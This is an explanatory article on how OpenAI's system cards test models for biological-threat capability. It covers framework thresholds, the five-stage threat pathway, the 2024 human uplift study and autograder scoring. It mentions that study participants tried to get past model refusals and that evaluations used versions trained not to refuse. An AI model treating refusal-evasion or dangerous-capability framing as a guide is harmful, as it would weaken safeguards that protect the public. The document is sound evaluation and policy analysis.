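# How OpenAI's system cards test AI models on the stages of creating a biological threat

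## What the tests must decide: thresholds, stages and system cards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how much its new AI models could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany models at release and describe their safety tests, the results and the safeguards OpenAI applied. Biology is only part of each card. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), for instance, also reports how often o1 complied with harmful requests, invented facts or relied on stereotypes. The biological tests have greater consequences because they help determine whether OpenAI may release a model at all, and with what protections.

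The rules for that decision come from the Preparedness Framework, a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself and can amend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, governed the cards up to February 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), or version 2, replaced it on 15 April 2025. Both concern rare and very large harms. Version 2 sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

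### How a test result becomes a level

In the o1 card, OpenAI describes how it sets a model's risk level under the 2023 rules. The company's Preparedness team runs tests that it calls indicators and maps the results onto four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews this mapping and sets the level. When a result reaches an indicator's threshold, or seems about to, the group analyses the data further before it decides.

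Version 2 kept this arrangement and named its parts. Every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI sets in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives are slower and more expensive. Specialists may try to get the model to give dangerous help, outside organisations may run their own assessments, or researchers may run a laboratory study.

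The group only makes recommendations. Under version 2, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without consulting the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

A reader who knows a model's score cannot work out from OpenAI's framework which level the model should be assigned. OpenAI assigns the level by what it calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, and the framework gives no values for the indicative thresholds. The 2023 version contained a sample scorecard, but with placeholders such as "X%" instead of figures.

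OpenAI also treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that the testers missed. Under version 2, the company has to allow for this in its assessment. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and the group again has to judge how much weaker.

### The thresholds of 2023 and 2025

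The 2023 framework put biological threats in one category with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN). A model rated Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model was rated Medium if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat, meaning one that already exists. OpenAI considered the danger at this level limited because such experts already have the knowledge and a professional reputation.

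A model counted as High if it could give the same kind of help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (the framework's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course). It also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse to come. A model counted as Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enabled anyone to create a known threat, or could carry out the entire technical process through connected equipment with no human involved.

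OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower after safety measures. If a model tested as High before those measures, OpenAI had to add enough of them to bring it down to Medium, which could include restricting access to trusted users. It also had to tighten security to prevent theft of the model. If a model tested as Critical, OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards brought it down to High.

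In Version 2, OpenAI abolished the Low and Medium ratings on the ground that they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is partly true, since a Medium rating never stopped a release. It is slightly at odds with the o1 card, though, where OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on CBRN partly because that risk had recently risen to Medium.

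Two biological thresholds remained, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat "without human intervention". The category now covers only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI uses the biological tests as indicators for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

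The conditions for release changed as well. A High model needs security controls, and before OpenAI releases it, it also needs safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI also gave up what it called "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". Presumably the flaw is that a model scores badly when it refuses to answer test questions, even if a determined user could get past the refusals. Under Version 2, OpenAI instead measures capability on a model that hardly ever refuses and judges the safeguards separately.

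As worded, the new thresholds are narrower in places. A model that helped an expert create a novel but only moderately dangerous threat was High in 2023 and reaches neither threshold in 2025. A model that let completely untrained people create a known threat was Critical in 2023; under version 2 it would be High, which allows release with safeguards. Help for experts with known threats, which defined the old Medium level, no longer has a threshold, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) still lists it as a second route to harm, beside the novice route, that the company addressed before launch.

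### What counts as helping a novice

The High threshold depends partly on uplift, which the tests have to make measurable. Uplift is the improvement a person gains from a model over what other resources already allow, and this is what "counterfactual" refers to. A model that recites a textbook perfectly provides no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. The 2023 sample scorecard illustrates a direct measurement, in which some participants would use a search engine and a GPT model, others would use only a search engine, and the uplift would be the difference in their success. OpenAI imagined running this comparison with people who had doctorates and again with undergraduates. Most of the tests in the system cards have no human participants, so they measure what a model knows, and uplift has to be inferred from that.

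Version 2 set the baseline for comparison as the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with those already on the market, each could look harmless because it was only slightly better than the last. A fixed baseline shows how much these small improvements add up to. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

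The other idea is the novice, whom OpenAI defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This is someone with a little scientific training who is not a practising specialist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A study in which the typical novice still fails is strong evidence that a model is below High if the threshold concerns most novices, but weak evidence if one novice in ten thousand is enough. Version 2 does not specify the proportion, so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide.

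### The cards and the levels they assigned

The cards discussed here span ten months and both versions of the framework. The earliest cover o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer. The *o3-mini System Card* followed in January 2025 and covers a smaller reasoning model. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a system that searches the web in many steps and writes reports, and it warns that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of High. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) was the first to apply version 2, which OpenAI had adopted one day earlier. The last card covers ChatGPT agent, which combines web research with operating a browser and running code.

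| Model | Date of card | Framework | Biological level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 2023 | Medium |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 2023 | Medium |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 2023 | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | 2023 | Medium |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Version 2 | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Version 2 | Treated as High, as a precaution |

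OpenAI had dropped the Medium level the day before it released the o3 and o4-mini card, so "below High" covers everything it would once have called Low or Medium. The label does not mean that these two models were less capable than those above them in the table. The Medium rating in the deep research card belongs to the 2023 scale, although the web copy now includes a table of the version 2 thresholds, which OpenAI adopted seven weeks after the card's date.

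OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

### Five stages in place of one test

Nobody can directly test whether a model enables novices to create a biological threat, because that would mean giving novices the model and letting them try. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or producing biological weapons, and United States law makes the same acts a crime for individuals. Even with legal permission, an accident could hurt people outside the laboratory, and a successful trial would produce a weapon and a proven method for making another.

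OpenAI therefore divides the process into five stages and tests what a model knows about each. Ideation is planning what to attempt and how. Acquisition is obtaining the biological agent, magnification is producing more of it, formulation is preparing it for use, and release is exposing people to it. OpenAI groups the last four stages under the label "physical success" because they involve materials and practical work. The long-form questions on these stages require written answers, however, so a model can do well on them without anyone doing laboratory work.

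The length of the process is another reason to test its stages separately. In its analysis for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep returning to a model over weeks or months. A test of the whole process would take about as long and yield a single success or failure. Evaluators would learn little from a failure, since one early mistake could hide competence at everything that came after it. Questions on separate stages take far less time, experts can write down in advance what a good answer contains, and OpenAI can put the same questions to the next model and compare. By 2025, OpenAI was citing the faster pace of its releases as a reason to rely on automated tests and conduct deeper studies only occasionally.

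Dividing the process into stages also shows where a model's help would matter most. Help at a point where novices usually fail could add far more danger than help with something they manage anyway. OpenAI used this reasoning to pick out "critical" steps in its own account of how an attack would proceed. A step qualified only if failure would seriously delay or stop an attacker, if it recurred across different types of attacker, and if AI played a central part in getting through it.

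Many of the points where novices fail involve tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work. The 2023 framework named tacit knowledge as an example of the assistance that would make a model Medium. For the o1 card, OpenAI used questions whose answers a person could find only by tracking down the relevant papers' authors or by knowing people in the field. If a model can supply such answers, it removes a barrier that a search engine does not. Hands-on skill is another barrier, and in December 2024 OpenAI gave this as its reason for concluding that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

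Evaluators have to use the results from separate stages to judge the whole process, but a person who gets good advice at every stage may still fail to complete the project. OpenAI first used the five stages in a 2024 study that did measure people working with a model, though it too assessed only written answers.

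## Dividing the pathway into five tasks: the 2024 study with human participants

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. It tested whether people with GPT-4 and the internet wrote better answers about creating a biological threat than people with only the internet. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn the company when a model began to make dangerous information easier to obtain.

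OpenAI used human participants because a user can rephrase questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and so get better information than a fixed list of questions would. Putting the questions directly to GPT-4 would have been cheaper. The internet-only group provided the baseline for measuring uplift.

### How the study worked

Fifty of the 100 participants had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone completed the same five tasks, one for each stage, in random order so that practice would not favour any stage. The supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, and all but two people finished.

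The two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions. OpenAI considered it too sensitive to give to the students, who used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. One automated check found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a summary on LessWrong, concludes that the study probably underestimates how much GPT-4 could help students. Because the versions differed, the students' gains also can't be fairly compared with the experts'. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

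Participants with GPT-4 were free to ignore it, and a small share did. OpenAI kept these people in the analysis because a real attacker might also neglect a useful tool. The choice is defensible, but it probably makes the measured uplift smaller than the uplift for people who used the model.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, wrote the five tasks and their grading rubrics and trained the participants. One of its experts, who had a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience of assessing scientific threats, scored the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with a language model. The human graders were not told which answers came from the GPT-4 groups, but they may sometimes have guessed, since those answers tended to be longer and more detailed.

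Other early studies drew on the same firm, Gryphon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, lists it alongside the studies by the research organisation RAND, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenAI. These studies may therefore be less independent of one another than their different sponsors suggest.

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it gave the details, including tacit ones, needed to carry out those steps) and innovation (whether it contained a novel approach). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took, and participants rated how difficult it was.

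### What the design gave up

OpenAI gave each task a different biological agent and a different process so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. As a result, no participant followed a single pathway from planning to release. The scores therefore cannot show whether a person's choices at one stage would have worked at the next, or how many people would have completed all five. Differences in scores between stages are also hard to interpret, because information about one agent may be easier to find than information about another.

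Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects that the study "used just one threat scenario", but OpenAI describes five tasks on different agents. His concern about generalising from the results still applies in another form, because a single question represented each stage.

Under the accuracy rubric, if a participant left out an early step, the grader gave no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, since in practice the omission would have prevented them from succeeding. This rule makes high scores more meaningful but lower scores less informative. As Walsh points out, a person who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right scores about the same as a person who gets nothing right.

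Suppose part of a task has ten steps, and a participant using GPT-4 gets all of them except the second. She receives credit only for the first step, and any help GPT-4 gave with the last eight doesn't affect her score. If GPT-4 had also supplied the second step, she would have scored ten instead of one. The rule can therefore greatly understate or overstate how much GPT-4 helped. This makes scores more erratic, so a study needs more participants to find the same effect.

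OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for concern. In principle, only a 10 meant that an answer would work, but OpenAI thought scores close to 10 were worrying too. Outside the ideation task, hardly anyone would have met a threshold of 9 or 10.

A count of high scorers reflects the danger better than an average does, because one nearly complete answer matters more than slight improvements to several poor ones. But the count rises when a person improves from 7 to 8 and not when a person improves from 3 to 7. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised the study soon after it appeared, calls the threshold arbitrary. OpenAI itself listed the lack of a calibrated threshold for "meaningful" risk among the study's limitations.

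### What the participants' scores showed

GPT-4 raised average accuracy on almost every task in both cohorts, but none of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10-point scale) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (10-point scale) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No trend, low scores throughout | No trend, low scores throughout |
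| Time taken | No evidence of a reduction | No evidence of a reduction |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gain in completeness may be partly an artefact, because language models write long answers, while people who search the internet do not always write down every detail they find. OpenAI could not tell whether the GPT-4 groups had learned more or only written more down.

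There were some differences between stages. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet. Ideation was the only task on which more than a few people scored 9 or 10, which suggests that it was the easiest or had the most generous rubric. Marcus counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10 and found that the GPT-4 group did better on all five tasks. He compares this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which happens one time in 32.

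The comparison overstates the evidence because the five tasks were not independent. The same 25 people used GPT-4 on all of them, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in that group, the group would probably have done better on every task.

Marcus also points to formulation, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark, compared with one of the 25 without it. He describes this as a fourfold increase, and it would be alarming if it held up in a larger study. The numbers are too small to show whether it would. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached the mark either way, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

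A comment under *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* raises the separate problem that expert knowledge did not seem to help much on these tasks. The tasks may therefore not measure the gap between experts and other people, or they may depend on knowledge so specialised that most biologists with doctorates lack it. Another possible explanation is that the students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts.

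### The dispute over statistical significance

A result is conventionally significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A researcher who makes many comparisons will sometimes get such a result by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI tested each measure on each task in each cohort. If it counted all 50 combinations, the threshold for each comparison was 0.1%.

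In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. It did not specify which cohort it meant, though the experts had a much larger gain. Marcus argues that this was the right test, because the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a prior hypothesis, whereas the purpose of this study was to find out whether a language model makes people more accurate.

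Marcus seems to be right on the main question. The correction is reasonable for a claim about one stage in one cohort, but too strict for the question of whether GPT-4 helped overall. Still, OpenAI had five measures to choose from, and anyone who picks total accuracy after seeing the data can also mislead themselves. Marcus's proposal avoids this by using a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers commit to in advance.

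### How large an effect 25 people per group can detect

Even without the correction, the study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. To compare effects across different scales, they measure them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

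For two groups of 25 and the ordinary 5% test, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 25) = 2.80 × 0.283 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square root gives the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, and this uncertainty shrinks as the groups grow. An effect of 0.8 is large and would mean that the average person with GPT-4 outscored about 79% of the people without it.

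OpenAI tested only whether performance improved, not whether it worsened, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass and lowers the figure to about 0.7. Correcting for 50 comparisons raises it to more than 1.1.

The size of an effect in points depends on how widely scores varied. If the standard deviation on a task was 2 points, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is 1.6 points, almost twice the experts' average accuracy gain of 0.88 points. With the ordinary test, a study of this size would then detect a true gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 80 people in each group. On the same assumption, an observed gain of 0.88 points on one task is compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2 points.

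OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" is therefore stronger than the data support. The study found a mild uplift and could not rule out a larger one. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and it planned to use the results to work out how many participants a future study would need. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran a preliminary study before its own trial to confirm that its sample would be large enough. The trial, in which pairs of people wrote plans for fictitious attacks, found no significant uplift.

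Differences between people make the problem worse. In RAND's study, 15 teams of three wrote attack plans, some with a chatbot and some without, and RAND found that the chatbot had no significant effect. Partway through, RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models. Walsh recounts that it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

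Small trials still produced unstable averages in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned a hazardous task with either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so the difference came from the other three.

### OpenAI's case against relying on significance

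OpenAI argued that statistical significance was the wrong standard for a tripwire. Researchers designed most of the usual methods to prevent false positives, such as announcing that a drug works when it does not. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a false negative can do far more harm, because it could lead a company to release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. A false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards or a further study.

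Statistical significance also doesn't show whether an uplift is large enough to matter. In a study of ten thousand people, a gain of a tenth of a point could be significant but make no practical difference, while a study of 50 could miss a gain that mattered. OpenAI said it did not yet know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and it expected the answer to change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. It interpreted the results to mean that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to find information about biological threats. This is more cautious than the title of the LessWrong summary, which said there was no effect.

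Sample size still matters, because a small study is more likely to miss a real effect whatever standard its authors use to interpret it. But researchers can learn more from a small study by looking at how people used the model. Walsh suggests examining which steps participants missed and why. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study in which people without laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, was also too small to give a significant result. It recommends concentrating on how a model helps.

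Later trials have been larger or have found larger effects, but their results are mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, though it modestly improved their progress on them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists, in a table of earlier work, a computer-based study of 57 novices who were 4.16 times as accurate with models newer than GPT-4. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to how much later models can improve written answers, and even a large improvement may not carry over to the laboratory.

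### The follow-up trial with GPT-4o

OpenAI ran another human trial for GPT-4o, a later model, and reported it in the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024. Gryphon again helped to design the questions and rubrics, which covered all five stages. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to one of three conditions: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Novices could therefore use a version without refusals, unlike the students in the earlier study.

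The results appear only in a bar chart of pass rates. The card's text gives no percentages, number of participants or significance tests, and it does not define a pass. One commentator estimates from the heights of the bars that novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet passed 30–50%. *GPT-4o system card*, a LessWrong post about the document, likewise concludes that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users", remarks that OpenAI never says so, and finds it puzzling that novices score about as well as experts.

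If those readings are right, the effect was much larger than in January. With groups of 25, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect a rise from 25% to 60% roughly three times in four, so finding an effect this large would not require an unusually large study. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats, saying that it did not advance the relevant capabilities enough to reach Medium. Medium required meaningful help for experts in creating a threat, so higher pass rates on written questions did not automatically meet it. But OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the pass rates, and outsiders cannot check the rating without the numbers.

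Human trials are also hard to repeat for every model. OpenAI described them as expensive because of participants' pay, software and security. Pay for the sessions was probably a small part of this, since Walsh gives the experts' rate as $100 an hour, or at most $25,000 for 50 people over five hours. In each new trial, another group of people also learns something about biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI kept the 2024 study small. OpenAI used the same stages and Gryphon's rubrics in later evaluations, including those in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but in these the models answered the questions without a human user.

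## Scoring a model alone on the five stages

OpenAI tests what a model knows without a human user by giving it long-form biorisk questions, which cover all five stages and require written answers. OpenAI says the questions test whether the model can supply sensitive information such as laboratory protocols, tacit knowledge and accurate plans. Because the answers are written, a model can't guess its way to a good score, as it might on a multiple-choice test. They also have to be checked for correctness, and OpenAI used another language model for most of the grading.

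### From question to score

OpenAI again worked with Gryphon Scientific to design the questions and rubrics. An autograder, which is a language model, scores the tested model's answers against a rubric. OpenAI uses a version of o1-preview without safety refusals as the autograder, presumably because a model with those refusals would decline to score answers about dangerous biology. OpenAI compared the autograder's scores with the judgement of "a trusted biosecurity expert" and used the expert's feedback to adjust the rubric and improve the autograder.

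Automatic marking allows OpenAI to collect far more answers than a person could read, which is useful because a model answers the same question differently each time. In the September 2024 chart, each score is the average of 200 trials. If a model passes 20% of 200 independent trials, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

OpenAI does not specify whether it ran 200 trials of each question or 200 for a whole stage.

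In September 2024, o1-preview graded its own answers as well as those of other models. If the rubric leaves a detail open, o1-preview may accept a mistake that it would make itself. OpenAI still used it as the autograder when testing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but by then it was grading more capable models that could search the web. An autograder weaker than the model it grades might reject a correct answer that the rubric doesn't include. OpenAI had a reason to keep o1-preview, because replacing it would have made new scores harder to compare with old ones. But that comparison also depends on the rubric staying the same, and OpenAI does not say when it revised the rubric.

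### What OpenAI has not published

None of these cards includes the rubrics, the number of questions or the rate at which the autograder agreed with the expert. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the rubrics, since a list of what a correct answer must contain could help an attacker. The two figures would reveal nothing dangerous, and without them nobody outside OpenAI can work out how far to trust the scores.

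Suppose the autograder marks 90% of answers correctly and is equally reliable on good and bad ones. If 12.5% of a model's answers deserve to pass, the autograder will pass nine-tenths of those and, by mistake, one-tenth of the rest:

(0.125 × 0.9) + (0.875 × 0.1) = 0.20

The model would get 20% when it deserved 12.5%, while a model that deserved 90% would get 82%. OpenAI's autograder may be better or worse than this.

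Even if OpenAI published an agreement rate, readers would need to know how it was measured. In the 2024 study, a second expert confirmed the first one's scores, but here OpenAI mentions only one expert, so readers can't tell whether other specialists would have marked the answers differently. The rate would also be higher than on new answers if OpenAI measured it on the same answers it had used to improve the rubric. OpenAI does not say whether it kept any answers back for a final check.

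The number of questions matters because the 2024 study had only one task per stage. If a stage still has very few questions, 200 trials show how consistently a model answers them, but not how well it would answer other questions about the same stage. In the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its 95% confidence intervals can be too narrow for "very small datasets" because they treat the set of questions as fixed and reflect only the variation between attempts.

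For example, suppose a stage has four questions, and a model always passes one and fails the other three. It scores 25% every time, so the confidence interval has zero width. Yet replacing a single question could change the score to 0% or 50%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the o3 card and two other developers' reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that McCaslin co-wrote. Its 28 criteria include stating how many questions a test has and whether the developer compared the autograder with human graders or other autograders. OpenAI at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to the long-form biorisk questions, and 11 of the 20 that applied to a test of laboratory troubleshooting in the same card.

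Reed and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements are subjective. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited each company to object. A developer could still get credit for a detail it withheld for security reasons if a third party vouched for it. None of the three developers printed an example question. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary, would help readers judge how difficult a private test is without revealing the rest of it.

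### Stage results from o1-preview to ChatGPT agent

The bars in the September 2024 chart have no numbers on them. In the text of that card and the later ones, OpenAI describes the stage scores in words or gives only a minimum.

| Date of card | Model | Four physical success stages | Ideation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Performed well, often far above GPT-4o | Performed poorly |
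| December 2024 | o1 | Performed well, often far above GPT-4o | Performed poorly |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Twice GPT-4o's pass rate or above 20% | Not mentioned |
| February 2025 | Deep research, without browsing | Above 20% | Above 20% |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Above 20% | Above 20% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, and o3 with browsing | Above 20% | Above 20% |

The results up to April 2025 come from research versions without safety refusals. The versions meant for release refused many of the questions and could score zero for that reason alone. OpenAI does not say in its account of this test which version of ChatGPT agent it used.

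OpenAI describes the o1 models' advantage over GPT-4o as "significant uplifts". "Uplift" here means a difference between two models' scores, not what a person gains from using a model.

Deep research is the first model in the table that OpenAI reports as scoring above 20% on ideation. OpenAI said the model had "meaningfully improved over prior models". For later models, the reported result stays the same. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether ChatGPT agent scored 25% or 85% on a given stage, or which stage was its strongest. Deep research passed 20% without web access, whereas ChatGPT agent was tested with browsing, so their results are not directly comparable.

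### What a score of 20% means

The 20% figure appears in the o3-mini card, where OpenAI reports that the model achieved "either 2x GPT-4o pass rate or >20% pass rate" on the four physical success stages. OpenAI gives no reason for either standard and does not say which one the model met on each stage. The first standard could be very easy to meet, since if GPT-4o passed 3% of the time on some stage, o3-mini needed only 6%. In the later cards, OpenAI dropped the first standard and kept the 20% one, again without justifying it.

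Even the unit is unclear. The September 2024 chart measures "accuracy", while the o3-mini card refers to a pass rate. If accuracy means the average share of the rubric that an answer satisfies, a model could score 20% by always supplying a fifth of what is needed and never producing a usable answer. If 20% is a pass rate, one answer in five is good enough to pass, and a persistent user could probably get one. The chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is:

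1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The user would still have to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which would be hard for a novice.

OpenAI does not say whether the autograder follows the 2024 study's rule of giving no credit for steps after a missed one. If it does, some low-scoring answers may be nearly complete, and 20% is more worrying than it looks.

OpenAI gives no expert baseline for this test in the text of the cards. The closest human comparison is the human trial of GPT-4o, in which novices with only the internet passed 20–30% of the time, by one commentator's reading of the chart. If the questions and pass mark were the same, a model scoring just above 20% would do about as well as a novice with a search engine, which would be weak evidence of uplift. OpenAI never makes this comparison, and it may have set the pass mark differently.

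The 20% figure may be one of the indicative thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance under version 2 of its framework, though OpenAI doesn't identify it as one and used it before adopting that version. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini reached 20% on every stage, but the Safety Advisory Group still placed them below High. Either 20% indicated a capability level below High, or the group gave more weight to other evidence. The cards don't contain enough information to tell which.

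### Saturation far below the top of the scale

A test is saturated when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, usually because they all score close to the maximum. OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that this test was "reaching a point of saturation", and made similar remarks about deep research in February and about o3 and o4-mini in April. These remarks are puzzling because the reported minimum of 20% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

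The actual scores may have been much higher than the minimum. But less than a month after the first remark, OpenAI reported that deep research had meaningfully improved on earlier models, which would have been hard to show on a saturated test. The improvement might have been in ideation, since o1 had done poorly on it and OpenAI didn't mention o3-mini's result.

I think OpenAI probably meant something slightly different by the word. In the deep research card, it explains that models without refusals "seem to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information". That claim is about what the models can do and doesn't depend on their scoring near 100%.

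OpenAI probably meant that the test was no longer reassuring. Answering written questions is easier than creating a threat, so a model that clearly fails the test is unlikely to help an attacker much. Once models stop failing, the test can no longer rule out substantial help, and higher scores add little information because a good written answer does not show that a novice could do the work. On this interpretation, the test had served most of its purpose by early 2025, although OpenAI reported it for at least three more launches.

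### The low scores on ideation

OpenAI does not explain in any of these cards why the o1 models did poorly on ideation. The result is surprising because people in the 2024 study seemed to find ideation the easiest stage, although the questions may have been different.

Refusals are one possible cause. OpenAI says the research version of o1 lacked the released model's additional safety training, whereas the research version of o3-mini was actively trained not to refuse, so o1 might have declined some questions. But when OpenAI tested the release version of deep research, it reported scores of zero on the physical success stages and did not report zeros for ideation. If refusals were more common on the physical stages, they probably don't explain why o1 did worse on ideation.

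Deep research passed 20% on ideation without browsing, so a lack of web access doesn't explain it either. The rubric might, because planning questions tend to have several reasonable answers, and an autograder that checks for particular points could mark down a sensible plan that leaves them out. Later models may also have become better at planning. Checking either explanation would require the rubric and the answers.

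OpenAI rated o1 Medium because the model could help experts with "operational planning". This phrase probably refers to planning the practical work, on which o1 did well, and not to ideation, so the low scores probably don't conflict with the rating. OpenAI writes that the release versions of o3 and o4-mini refused all the "operational planning steps" on this test, and deep research's refusals were on the physical stages.

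### Comparing models' answers with experts' answers

For the o1 card, OpenAI also had 46 biology experts compare models' answers to the long-form questions with answers from human experts. It drew each human answer at random from the three highest-scoring responses by experts who had only the internet in its GPT-4o trial. This made the comparison harder for the models than average expert answers would have. OpenAI also adjusted the formatting to reduce differences in style.

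The evaluators chose which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. A win rate of 50% means they preferred the model's answer as often as the human's. The figures for o1 come from December 2024, and the others come from OpenAI's September card, for which there were 44 evaluators. All the figures are for versions of the models without the safety training intended for release.

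| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

The September evaluators made 5,575 comparisons across five versions of the models, or about 1,100 for each if OpenAI divided them evenly. If these comparisons were independent, a win rate near 73% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The true margin is wider because the same people judged many answers and the same few human answers were used repeatedly. The difference in accuracy between o1-preview and o1 could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over GPT-4o is too large to be.

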